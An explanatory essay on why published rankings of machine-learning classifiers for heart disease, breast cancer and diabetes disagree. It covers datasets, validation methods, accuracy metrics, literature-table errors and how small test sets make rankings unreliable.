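# Why published rankings of medical classifiers disagree, and what this shows about evaluation

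## How a study comes to name a best classifier

Researchers who compare machine-learning algorithms on the same disease often name different winners, sometimes even when they start with the same patients. *Enhancing Heart Disease Prediction Accuracy through Machine Learning Techniques and Optimization* (Chandrasekhar and Peddakrishna, 2023) ranked logistic regression first of six algorithms, while *Score and Correlation Coefficient-Based Feature Selection for Predicting Heart Failure Diagnosis* ranked it last of five, though both studies started with the same 303 patients.

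Each algorithm in such a comparison takes a table of past patients, with a row for each patient, a column for each measurement (the features, such as age or blood pressure) and a column for the diagnosis. It uses this table to produce a classifier, a rule that assigns a new patient to a class such as "disease" or "no disease". Researchers then score the classifiers on patients whose diagnosis they already know and rank the algorithms by score. The abstract reports the top-ranked algorithm as the "best". Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing different supervised machine learning algorithms for disease prediction*, found 48 articles of this kind when they searched two databases in October 2018, and many more have appeared since.

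### How each algorithm decides a case

Seven algorithms appear repeatedly in these papers. Each relies on an assumption about the data and tends to do well where that assumption roughly holds.

Naive Bayes multiplies frequencies from past patients. Suppose half of them had heart disease, and chest pain on exercise and an abnormal exercise ECG each occurred in 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. For a new patient with both findings, the product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 for disease and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 for no disease, so the classifier gives disease a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%. This probability is correct only if the findings are independent within each class. If they always occurred together, the second would add no information and the correct probability would be 75%. Clinical variables often overlap, a weakness that *Acentric artificial intelligence with deep feature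 engineering* notes for heart data, though naive Bayes can still pick the right class when its probability is exaggerated. For numeric measurements, the usual version also assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get $z$, and converts $z$ into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the prediction is "disease". In this model, each extra year of age or unit of cholesterol shifts the log-odds of disease by a fixed amount, whatever the patient's other values. If risk rises only after a feature passes a certain level, or two features matter only in combination, plain logistic regression can't represent the pattern unless someone adds the right term.

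K-nearest neighbours (k-NN) needs hardly any training. To classify a new patient, it finds the k most similar patients in the table and chooses the most common diagnosis among them. The choice of k can change the diagnosis. Uddin and colleagues illustrate a case that falls in one class with three neighbours and in the other with five. The method assumes that patients with similar measurements share a diagnosis, but how similar two patients appear depends on the units. Cholesterol takes values like 220, while the ECG change on exercise takes values like 1.0, so without rescaling, cholesterol dominates the comparison. After rescaling, every feature counts equally, including the useless ones.

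A decision tree is a flow chart. Each branching point tests one feature (is the maximum heart rate above 150?), and the patient moves down the branches to an end point that assigns a class. Many papers use J48, the name that Weka, a free data-mining package, gives to the C4.5 tree-building algorithm. A tree relies on cut-offs on one feature at a time to separate the classes. It handles combinations of features well but smooth trends badly, because it needs many cut-offs to represent a gradual rise in risk. Deep trees are also unstable, so changing a few patients in the training data may produce a different tree.

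Random forest reduces the instability by growing many trees, each on a random part of the training data, and taking a majority vote of their predictions. It keeps the assumption about cut-offs and adds another, that the trees misclassify different patients, because voting cannot correct an error that all the trees share.

Boosting also combines trees, but builds them one after another. Each small tree corrects the errors of those before it, and the final answer is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs. AdaBoost, XGBoost and CatBoost are versions of this method. Boosting relies on the remaining errors containing a pattern. If they are mostly noise or wrong diagnoses in the data, the later trees fit patients whom no sensible rule would classify correctly.

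A support vector machine (SVM) treats each patient as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. It then finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin, meaning the gap between the boundary and the nearest patients on either side, with a penalty for patients who end up on the wrong side. One of its settings, the kernel, allows a curved boundary. The assumption is that the classes lie reasonably far apart in that space once the features are on comparable scales, and Uddin and colleagues list noisy data among its weak points. Weka users know the SVM as SMO, after sequential minimal optimization, the procedure that trains it. (*A systematic comparison of supervised classifiers* (2013) has a handy table of these Weka names.)

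### From a public file to a table of scores

A typical study begins with a downloaded dataset, such as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988). This file contains the data on the 303 patients above, who had their coronary arteries examined by angiography in Cleveland. It has 76 columns, but published experiments use only 14 of them (13 features and the outcome). The outcome is a grade from 0 to 4, where 0 means that no major vessel had lost more than half its diameter. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988) lists 164 patients at grade 0 and 55, 36, 35 and 13 at grades 1 to 4, respectively. Nearly all researchers merge grades 1 to 4 into a single "disease" class.

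The data is cleaned next, and after this step two papers that cite the same 303 patients can be training on quite different tables. Some records have missing values. Chandrasekhar and Peddakrishna's survey of earlier work includes teams that dropped the incomplete records, leaving 297, and others that filled the gaps with estimates from similar patients. One team in the survey cut the 13 features down to 4, while *Score and Correlation Coefficient-Based Feature Selection* expanded them to 60.

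The researchers then set aside some patients' records before training and use them only for the final test. These records are called a holdout. A common choice is to train on 80% of the patients and test on 20%, which for this file means 242 and 61 patients. Researchers need a holdout because a flexible algorithm can memorise its training patients. In the study with 60 features, the decision tree and the random forest both scored 100% on the 242 training patients, but SVM and k-NN did best on the 61 new ones, at about 90%.

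Cross-validation gets more use out of a small file. In the ten-fold version, researchers cut the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat until each part has had its turn as the test set, and average the ten scores. *An Enhanced Whale Optimization Algorithm with outpost and multi-population mechanisms* prints all ten for the Cleveland data, which few papers do:

| Algorithm | Lowest fold | Highest fold | Mean accuracy |
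|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 56.7% | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| Decision tree | 60.0% | 96.7% | 75.5% |
| k-NN | 63.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |

Each fold has 30 or 31 patients. Among these three algorithms, the SVM has the best average and the best score in seven folds, while the tree leads in two and k-NN in one. If someone had used only the last fold as a holdout, the tree would have won, with 29 of 30 patients classified correctly. Of the 50 winning results that Uddin and colleagues tabulate, 21 came from ten-fold cross-validation, and for 16 they found no validation method.

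Most algorithms also have settings that researchers must choose before training, such as the k in k-NN, the number of trees in a forest, or the kernel of an SVM. They can simply accept the software's defaults, or tune the settings by trying several values and keeping the best. *A systematic comparison of supervised classifiers* tested Weka's defaults first, then varied one setting at a time, then several together. Chandrasekhar and Peddakrishna used a grid search, which tries every combination on a list, and judged each combination by five-fold cross-validation.

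Tuning needs a separate set of patients, because settings chosen for their score on the test patients will look better on those patients than on anyone else. In *A Comprehensive Machine Learning Framework for Heart Disease Prediction*, Azimi Lamir, Razzagzadeh and Rezaei (2025) calculated the rescaling of features from the training set alone. But they plot k-NN's training and test scores for a range of k and describe the optimal k as the one with the highest test score.

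### What the scores measure

Azimi Lamir and colleagues also print the full count of right and wrong answers for their k-NN classifier on 61 test patients. Such a count is a confusion matrix. Taking the label 1 to mean disease, as they do, it looks like this:

| | Classifier answers "disease" | Classifier answers "no disease" |
|---|---|---|
| 32 patients with disease | 29 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) |
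| 29 patients without disease | 4 (false positives) | 25 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all patients the classifier labels correctly, which is (29 + 25)/61, or 88.5%. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it labels sick, 29/32 or 90.6%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it labels healthy, 25/29 or 86.2%. With 61 patients, one more correct label raises accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

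All three figures depend on the cut-off. Most classifiers give each patient a score, and lowering the cut-off for "disease" catches more of the sick but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

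Some papers add F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of "disease" predictions that are correct. Calibration and net benefit are separate properties. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and net benefit weighs the cases a model catches against its false alarms.

An accuracy figure means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the Cleveland data, 164 of 303 patients had no disease, so a classifier that always answers "no disease" has an accuracy of 54.1% and a sensitivity of zero.

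A respectable-looking accuracy may be no better than the baseline. One diabetes study in Uddin and colleagues' table covers 768 patients, the size of the much-used Pima file, and reports accuracies of 76.3% for naive Bayes, 73.8% for a decision tree and 65.1% for an SVM. In the Pima file, 500 of the 768 patients don't have diabetes, so predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would also score 65.1%. The SVM's result seems more likely to reflect unsuitable settings or unscaled features than a general weakness of SVMs, but it still counts as a loss in a tally of winners.

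Six files recur throughout this literature, and their baselines differ a good deal:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome | Commoner class (baseline accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart | 303 | Coronary artery narrowed by more than half | No disease, 54.1% |
| WBC (Wisconsin, original) | 699 | Breast tumour benign or malignant | Benign, 65.5% |
| WDBC (Wisconsin, diagnostic) | 569 | Breast tumour benign or malignant | Benign, 62.7% |
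| Ljubljana breast cancer | 286 | Cancer recurs or not | No recurrence, 70.3% |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | Positive test for diabetes | Negative, 65.1% |
| UCI chronic kidney disease | 400 | Kidney disease or not | Disease, 62.5% |

An accuracy of 75% would be 21 points above the baseline on the Cleveland data but not quite 5 points above it on the Ljubljana data. In the kidney file, which Rubini, Soundarapandian and Eswaran (2015) deposited as *Chronic Kidney Disease*, the sick outnumber the healthy, so always predicting the more common class gives perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Larger files can be even more imbalanced. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) uses the Cleveland and Pima files as small benchmarks alongside a telephone survey of 253,680 people, where the same rule is right 86% of the time.

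The three breast cancer files are easy to confuse. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), or WBC, has nine features, each rating a property of the cells, such as clump thickness, as a whole number from 1 to 10. Its successor, *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995), or WDBC, has 30 measurements that software computed from digitised images of cell nuclei. In the Ljubljana file, which the repository lists as *Breast Cancer* (1988), every patient already has cancer, and the task is instead to predict whether it returns. A paper that names the best algorithm "for breast cancer" may be referring to any of the three. Several of the six files also have defects, most obviously missing values.

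### Sorting the scores

Researchers then compare the scores and name the highest-scoring algorithm as the best. The margins can be small. Chandrasekhar and Peddakrishna tested six algorithms on the Cleveland data, keeping 20% of the file for testing. Logistic regression was the best single algorithm at 90.16%, which corresponds to 55 correct predictions for 61 test patients. Averaging the predictions of all six algorithms gave 93.44%, which corresponds to 57. When they applied the same procedure to a pool of 1,190 records from five heart files, including Cleveland, the best single algorithm was AdaBoost, at 90%.

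The conclusion also tends to be broader than the test behind it. *Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms in Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2025) compares eight algorithms on kidney disease and concludes that random forest is the most effective for detecting it. Part of the argument is that random forest had also done well in other researchers' studies on other datasets, including one on heart disease.

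Even sorting the classifiers by score can go wrong. Azimi Lamir and colleagues compared three algorithms on 303 heart patients, and in their abstract they report that random forest did best, with 91% accuracy. That figure is odd for a test set of 61, because 55 correct answers round to 90% and 56 round to 92%. In the text below their accuracy chart, they write that logistic regression has the highest bar and call it the most suitable model for the dataset.

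## Which algorithms published studies have named as best

Uddin and colleagues collected their 48 articles to find out which algorithm wins most often. They searched for "disease prediction" or "disease risk prediction" together with "machine learning" or "data mining", and found 336 different articles in English. They then used a program to select the 55 whose title, abstract or keywords named more than one algorithm. They removed four duplicate reports and three articles in which every algorithm had the same accuracy. The remaining 48 articles contained 49 comparisons, because one article covered two diseases, and 50 winners, because one comparison ended in a tie.

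Random forest has the highest win rate in this tally, coming first in 9 of the 17 comparisons that included it (53%). SVMs came first more often, but in 13 of 29 comparisons, which is 45% (the article prints 41%). Decision trees, k-NN, naive Bayes and neural networks (which pass the features through layers of weighted sums) each came first in about 30% of their comparisons. Logistic regression came first in four or five of 20, depending on which of the article's tables is used. The tally doesn't show how often boosting came first, because it has no separate category for it.

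Uddin and colleagues suggest that these figures can help researchers choose an algorithm. But random forest's lead disappears in the disease with the most comparisons, and the figures would be a sensible guide only if the same algorithm tended to do best whatever the disease.

### The heart-disease comparisons

Of the 49 comparisons, 23 concern the heart. In the list of studies, SVMs and decision trees have four heart wins each, and the other five families have three each. But the list wrongly shows the decision tree as the winner in a 2014 study by Venkatalakshmi and Shivsankar, even though it gives 84.01% for the tree and 85.03% for naive Bayes. With that row corrected, naive Bayes has four wins and decision trees have three, which matches the article's summary by disease.

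| Algorithm | Heart comparisons that included it | Wins (corrected) | Wins expected by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 3 | 3.8 |
| SVM | 10 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Neural network | 9 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Random forest | 9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| k-NN | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the number of wins each algorithm would get on average if the winner of every comparison were picked at random. A comparison of two algorithms adds half a win to each, and a comparison of five adds a fifth. The actual counts are close to these averages. Only k-NN differs by more than one win, and it took part in just five comparisons. The counts therefore give no support for choosing random forest, or any other algorithm, for heart data. They also don't prove that the algorithms are equally good, because 23 comparisons would reveal only a large difference.

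Random forest won nine of the 49 comparisons, more than the roughly six expected if winners were drawn at random. Six of those nine wins came from only eight comparisons on other conditions, such as diabetes and lung cancer.

The heart disease studies also cover very different tasks. Jin and colleagues predicted heart failure from 20,000 electronic health records, Mansoor and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital among women with one type of heart attack, and Juhola and colleagues detected genetic heart diseases from calcium signals. There's no particular reason to expect one algorithm to perform best on all three, so disagreement among these studies is less puzzling than disagreement among studies of the same patients.

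### Different winners on the Cleveland data

The sharpest clash in the list is between two studies with 303 records each. Marikani and Shyamala (2017), in *Prediction of Heart Disease using Supervised Learning Algorithms*, used the Cleveland data. Khateeb and Usman (2017) also had 303 records. The list gives these accuracies:

| Algorithm | Marikani and Shyamala | Khateeb and Usman |
|---|---|---|
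| SVM | 100% | not included |
| Random forest | 96.3% | not included |
| Decision tree | 95.4% | 76.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.7% | 66.7% |
| k-NN | 75.7% | 79.2% |

The highest accuracy in the second study, 79.2%, is lower than four of the five scores in the first. k-NN ranks last in the first study and first in the second, and the decision tree's accuracy differs by more than 18 points between them. Uddin and colleagues found ten-fold cross-validation in Khateeb and Usman's paper but no validation method in the other. Testing the SVM on its own training patients could explain its perfect score, but the list isn't enough to establish that this happened. The 75.7% in the last row may belong to an algorithm other than k-NN, because Marikani and Shyamala's abstract names neural networks as one of their five methods and doesn't mention k-NN.

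Even a single team can get several winners from this file. Alotaibi and Alzahrani (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms and Data Mining Techniques*, tested seven algorithms on three versions of the Cleveland data: the original, one with artificial patients added to even out the classes, and one with patients removed for the same purpose. For each version they tried all 13 features, a selection of seven, and a set of new features computed from the originals. They scored everything twice, once on a 30% holdout and once by ten-fold cross-validation. That makes 18 settings, and five different algorithms came first in at least one of them:

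| Algorithm | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 5 |
| Naive Bayes | 4 |
| SVM | 4 |
| Random forest | 2, plus a tie with logistic regression |
| Logistic regression | 2, plus the same tie |

Alotaibi and Alzahrani call naive Bayes "the most appropriate classifier to be used with whatever feature sets". They chose it because it had the highest single accuracy, 87.91%, which corresponds to 80 of 91 test patients classified correctly. It reached the same accuracy with all three feature sets, so three of its four wins come from the same holdout. When they cross-validated on the same original file, AdaBoost and the SVM ranked first instead.

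Earlier results on the file are just as mixed. *Heart Disease Risk Prediction Expending of Classification Algorithms* (Mary, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reviews seven studies that used 303 records from the UCI repository. Logistic regression did best in two, random forest in two, and an SVM, naive Bayes and a combination of J48 trees in one each. The best accuracies ranged from 81% to 95%. In the paper's own test of ten algorithms, an SVM did best on the 303 records, with 83.49% accuracy. On a file of 1,025 records from the data-sharing site Kaggle, which has the same 13 features, Simple CART, a decision tree, did best, with 98.44%. Mary and colleagues attribute the change to the number of records and the values in them.

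Two other heart disease papers rank algorithms in nearly opposite orders. Ratnasari, Wahidin and colleagues used the 297 complete Cleveland records in *Machine Learning untuk Klasifikasi Penyakit Jantung*. Rui's 2025 conference paper, *Machine Learning Solutions for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, used combined data from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach.

| Algorithm | Ratnasari and colleagues | Rui |
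|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84.7% | 83% |
| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 82% |
| Random forest | 81.7% | 98% |
| SVM | 81.0% | 91% |
| k-NN | 73.0% | 87% |
| Boosting | 71.3% (AdaBoost) | 96% (gradient boosting) |

The two algorithms at the top of the first column are at the bottom of the second. Their accuracy hardly changes, but they fall in rank because all the others improve, the SVM by 10 points and boosting by about 25. The algorithms that improve are the ones that can fit individual patients closely, which suggests looking at the data before concluding anything about the algorithms. The boosting results aren't directly comparable because the two columns use different kinds of boosting.

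Ratnasari and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.502 for naive Bayes and 0.48 for logistic regression, about what random scoring would produce. A classifier that is right for 84% of patients in a dataset this balanced must have a much higher AUC, so at least one set of figures contains an error.

*Heart Disease Classification–Based on the Best Machine Learning Model* (Rahma and Salman, 2022) reports 96.9% for naive Bayes, 95.1% for k-NN and 87.4% for an SVM on 303 records. But Rahma and Salman first replaced the recorded diagnosis with five classes of their own, which a short program assigned from the patients' features. For example, the program assigned the class "cholesterol" to patients who didn't meet the conditions for the first two classes and had cholesterol below 200. The classifiers then had to recover the program's rules from the same features the rules use, so naive Bayes's first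 place is little evidence of how well it would detect heart disease.

### Breast cancer

Only five comparisons in the tally by Uddin and colleagues concern breast cancer, and neural networks performed best in two of them. Many more comparisons use the Wisconsin files. The table below draws on three papers that review earlier work. *Analysis of Breast Cancer detection using different Machine learning techniques* covers Salama and colleagues (2012), Chaurasia and Pal (2014), Asri and colleagues (2016) and Hazra and colleagues (2016). *A Comparative Analysis of Data Mining Techniques on Breast Cancer Diagnosis Data* (Alshammari and Mezher, 2020) adds a result from Chaurasia, Pal and Tiwari (2018) and one of its own. *Exploring the Best Machine Learning Models for Breast Cancer Prediction in Wisconsin* (Al Mamun, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) adds Abdulkareem and colleagues (2021), Hossin and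 colleagues (2023) and its own comparison.

| Study | Dataset | Algorithms and accuracy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salama and colleagues | WBC | J48, SVM, neural network, naive Bayes, k-NN; best 97.28% | Neural network with J48 |
| Salama and colleagues | WDBC | The same five; best 97.7% | SVM, alone or with a neural network |
| Chaurasia and Pal | WBC | SVM 96.19%, k-NN 95.90%, decision tree 95.46% | SVM |
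| Asri and colleagues | WBC | SVM 97.13%; C4.5, naive Bayes and k-NN all about 95% | SVM |
| Hazra and colleagues | WDBC | SVM 98.5%, naive Bayes 97.3%, a combined classifier 97.3% | SVM |
| Chaurasia, Pal and Tiwari | 683 records, probably WBC | Naive Bayes 97.36%, neural network 96.77%, J48 93.41% | Naive Bayes |
| Alshammari and Mezher | WBC | 13 methods in Weka, including k-NN 98.2%, random forest 96.4%, logistic regression 92.8% | k-NN, tied with a close variant |
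| Abdulkareem and colleagues | Wisconsin, version unclear | XGBoost 99.02%, random forest | XGBoost |
| Hossin and colleagues | WDBC | Eight, including SVM, random forest and two kinds of boosting; best 99.12% | Logistic regression |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | WDBC | Neural network 98.13%, SVM 97.78%, k-NN 96.21%, naive Bayes 94.16% | Neural network |

The Wisconsin studies agree more than the list of winners suggests, at least on the SVM being a good choice for these files. The ten rows contain seven different winners, which looks as confusing as the heart literature, but naive Bayes, k-NN and XGBoost each won in a study that didn't include an SVM. The SVM won four of the seven comparisons that included it, and in the 2025 comparison it missed first place by about two patients in 569.

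The agreement is about very small differences, though. Chaurasia and Pal's three algorithms are within 0.73 percentage points of each other, a difference of five patients in 683. The best algorithm can also change from one breast cancer dataset to another. Al Mamun and colleagues describe a 2021 study by El Rahman in which random forest did best on WBC and an SVM on WDBC. In the resampling experiment in *Analysis of Breast Cancer detection using different Machine learning techniques*, an SVM did best on WBC and J48 on the Ljubljana data.

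Boosting's rank varies between studies. It beat random forest, the only rival mentioned, in Abdulkareem and colleagues' study, but lost to logistic regression in Hossin and colleagues' study, which compared more algorithms. In the heart comparisons above, it came second in 2025, last on the 297 Cleveland patients, and first in more of the 18 settings than any other algorithm. Those three heart results come from three different boosting algorithms, which a tally with a single boosting category would hide.

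### What a count of wins leaves out

Counting wins does avoid comparing scores from separate studies. Uddin and colleagues point out that such comparisons can be misleading, so they only compared algorithms within a study. For example, Rahma and Salman cite a study in which random forest had 85.71% accuracy on 303 heart records, while *Machine learning approach for predicting cardiovascular disease in Bangladesh* lists heart studies in which it had 97.7% and 100%. That range is wider than most of the gaps between the best and worst algorithms within a single paper.

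A win only means that an algorithm beat the others tested in the same study. In the listed heart studies, decision trees won only against naive Bayes, neural networks or both. They won none of the five comparisons that also included an SVM, random forest, logistic regression or k-NN.

Looking at pairs of algorithms avoids this problem but creates a new one. These are the results for three pairs across all 49 comparisons:

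| Pair | Comparisons with both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest and SVM | 14 | Random forest ahead in 11, SVM in 2, 1 split between accuracy and AUC |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 8 | Logistic regression ahead in 5, random forest in 3 |
| SVM and logistic regression | 12 | SVM ahead in 7, logistic regression in 5 |

Random forest beats the SVM, the SVM beats logistic regression, and logistic regression beats random forest. No ranking of the three fits all of these results. The last two margins are small, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it shows that the wins are weak evidence for a general ranking.

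The tally doesn't record the size of a win either. In a study of 47 people by Toshniwal and colleagues, random forest beat an SVM by 98.49% to 98.41%. In a diabetes study by Tapak and colleagues, an SVM had an AUC of 0.979 and the runner-up 0.763. Each result adds one win, whether or not the gap is larger than chance would produce. The tally leaves out ties between all the algorithms, because Uddin and colleagues excluded the three articles that reported them. It also doesn't record how high the winning score was. Mary and colleagues cite two heart studies won by J48, one with 99% accuracy and the other with 56.76%.

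The tally of wins may count some experiments twice. In the list, a 2010 paper by Anbarasi and colleagues and a 2013 paper by Patel and colleagues both report 99.2% for the decision tree and 96.5% for naive Bayes. It seems more likely that one paper repeats the other's results, or that both have a common source, than that two independent experiments produced the same pair of figures. Two other heart papers in the list both report 99.25% for neural networks, so they may also share a result.

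The Venkatalakshmi entry isn't the only mistake made in copying results into a literature table. Alshammari and Mezher credit random forest with 99.48% but cite a paper whose title names Rotation Forest, a different algorithm. They also cite a single paper for two winners, the SVM at 97.13% and naive Bayes at 97.36%. Alotaibi and Alzahrani write in their text that logistic regression had the best accuracy in an earlier Cleveland study, at 82.75%, but in their table they list naive Bayes as that study's best.

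Original results can have the same problem. In one table, Alshammari and Mezher give logistic regression an average recall of 0.99, tied with k-NN for the highest. In another, they give it 92.8% accuracy, the lowest of their 13 methods apart from one that always predicts the more common class. Weka's average recall equals accuracy, so one of the figures must be wrong. If the accuracy figure is wrong, logistic regression may have tied for first place.

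The most serious gap is that Uddin and colleagues list no validation method for 15 of the 49 comparisons (these 15 have 16 winners because one was a tie). These studies may have used a holdout that Uddin and colleagues did not record, but some may have tested classifiers on their training patients, which would favour the algorithms that memorise best. Eleven of the 15 are heart comparisons, including both of those with a perfect score. Without these 11, the SVM drops from four heart wins to one, and logistic regression moves into first place because it keeps all three of its wins.

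## What sample size does to a ranking

In many published rankings, the winner classifies only a handful more patients correctly than the runner-up. A small test set makes the scores noisy, so the order of the algorithms may be due to chance. A small training set can produce an order that is real but holds only at that size, because some algorithms need more data than others to do well. Testing on more patients reduces the noise but doesn't show how the algorithms would rank with more training data.

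### The error in one accuracy figure

Suppose a classifier would be right about a share $p$ of all future patients. Testing it on $n$ patients is then like tossing a coin $n$ times, with probability $p$ of heads each time. The number of correct answers has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is that number divided by $n$, so its standard error, the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is

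$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a classifier's true accuracy is 84%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 2.1 percentage points on the full Cleveland file of 303 patients and 4.7 points on a 61-patient holdout. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the same classifier could easily score anywhere from 80% to 88% on the full file and from 75% to 93% on the holdout.

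Varoquaux (2017) argues in *Cross-validation failure* that the coin-toss formula is a best case. He trained an SVM on simulated data, designed so that its true accuracy was about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. With 100 samples, the formula puts 90% of results within 7 points of the truth, but the range was about 10 points either way in both the simulations and real brain-imaging data. His rough guide is ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. Brain scans have correlated observations, which a table with one row per patient should mostly avoid. But the simulated data had no such correlations, and the errors were still larger than the formula predicts.

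He also looked at a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The organisers scored every entry twice, once on 30 people and once on 28 others, and the two scores often differed by about 15 points. *Validating the Validation* (2019) extended his simulations to the AUC and found that the usual error bars are often too narrow there too.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

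These studies nearly always test competing classifiers on the same patients, so a test set with many easy cases raises both scores. Checking whether the error ranges of two accuracies overlap doesn't account for this. The evidence for which classifier is better comes from the patients whom exactly one gets right, since patients whom both get right or both get wrong don't distinguish the two.

McNemar's test uses only those patients. Let $b$ be the number whom only classifier A gets right, and $c$ the number whom only B gets right. If the two are equally accurate, each of these patients is as likely to count for A as for B, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

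$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the classifiers were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for significance. The −1 corrects for patient counts being whole numbers. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, compared five tests and recommended this one for algorithms that are too slow to train more than once. He advised against treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate groups of patients.

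In the WBC comparison by Asri and colleagues, one of the SVM's published wins, the SVM had 97.13% accuracy and naive Bayes 95.99%. On 699 records, that is 679 correct answers against 671, a gap of eight patients. Whether this gap is significant depends on how much the two classifiers' errors overlap. With the correction, it is significant only if there are at most 12 patients for whom one classifier was right and the other wrong (10 against 2). Without the correction, the limit is 16 (12 against 4).

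The SVM made 20 errors and naive Bayes made 28. If they disagreed on only 12 patients, naive Bayes also misclassified 18 of the 20 patients the SVM got wrong. If it misclassified only 10 of those 20, they disagreed on 28 patients, and the statistic is 1.75. The two accuracies don't show how many errors the classifiers shared, so nobody can tell from them whether the SVM's win is significant.

The ranking is open to doubt. *Analysis of Breast Cancer detection using different Machine learning techniques* repeated the comparison on the 699 records and found a gap of seven patients, nearly the same as before. But after the paper dropped the 16 incomplete records and grouped the feature values into ranges, naive Bayes was ahead by four patients.

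The test also sets a minimum gap for a significant win. Even if the winner is right in every disagreement, it needs six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, because five give a statistic of only 3.2 and six give 4.2. So a gap of five patients or fewer can't be significant, whatever the size of the test set. The test therefore can't separate Chaurasia and Pal's three algorithms, which were only five patients apart on the WBC file, or the neural network and the SVM that finished two patients apart in the 2025 WDBC comparison. On a 61-patient holdout, the minimum gap of six patients is almost 10 percentage points.

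Even a significant result on McNemar's test applies only to the two trained classifiers being compared. The test doesn't measure how the result would change if both algorithms had trained on other patients, and Dietterich recommends it only where that variation is likely to be small. Cross-validation adds a further complication because the predictions come from several classifiers whose training sets overlap.

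### How many patients it takes to separate two algorithms

The same reasoning shows how large a test set needs to be. If each patient is scored +1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 otherwise, the average score is the gap in accuracy. If the classifiers disagree on a share $d$ of patients and the true gap $g$ is small, the variance per patient is about $d$, so the standard error of the gap measured on $n$ patients is about $\sqrt{d/n}$.

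For significance, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of reaching that, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \, d}{g^2}$$

With disagreement on 10% of patients and a true gap of 2 points, this is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or 1,960 patients.

| True gap in accuracy | Patients needed if classifiers disagree on 10% | If they disagree on 20% |
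|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 314 | 627 |

The largest of the six commonly reused files has 768 records. If two classifiers disagree on around 10% of patients, a study that tests each of the 303 Cleveland patients once has a reasonable chance of detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. If it does detect a 2-point gap, it will overestimate its size, because a measured gap must be at least 3.6 points to be significant with that many patients.

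Most comparisons report the order of the classifiers without testing for significance. If two classifiers have a true gap of 2 points and disagree on 10% of patients, the worse one comes out ahead about 12% of the time on 303 patients. On 61 patients, it comes out ahead about 24% of the time and ties about 15% of the time. Two careful teams, each with its own 61-patient holdout, could therefore easily name different winners.

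### The best of six equal algorithms

Most studies compare more than two algorithms, which makes luck more important. If six algorithms all have a true accuracy of 84%, their measured scores will still differ by chance, and one will come first.

The highest of six independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is on average equally far below it. If the six algorithms' errors were unrelated, the winner on 61 patients would score about 1.27 × 4.7, or 5.9 points, above its true accuracy.

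In practice, algorithms tend to fail on the same difficult patients, so their errors are correlated. The shared part of the error moves all six scores together and cancels out of the ranking. What remains for each algorithm has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$, where $d$ is again the share of patients on whom two of them disagree. Unrelated errors at 84% accuracy would mean disagreement on 27% of patients. The table compares this with disagreement on 10%:

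| | 303 test patients | 61 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors: winner's score above its true accuracy | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |
| Unrelated errors: gap between first and last | 5.3 points | 11.9 points |
| Disagreement on 10%: winner's score above its true accuracy | 1.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Disagreement on 10%: gap between first and last | 3.3 points | 7.3 points |

If a study tested six equally good algorithms on 61 held-out patients, the "best" would on average score nearly 88% accuracy and the "worst" about 80%, even if their errors were strongly correlated. A second study with different patients would find a similar spread but rank the algorithms in a different order.

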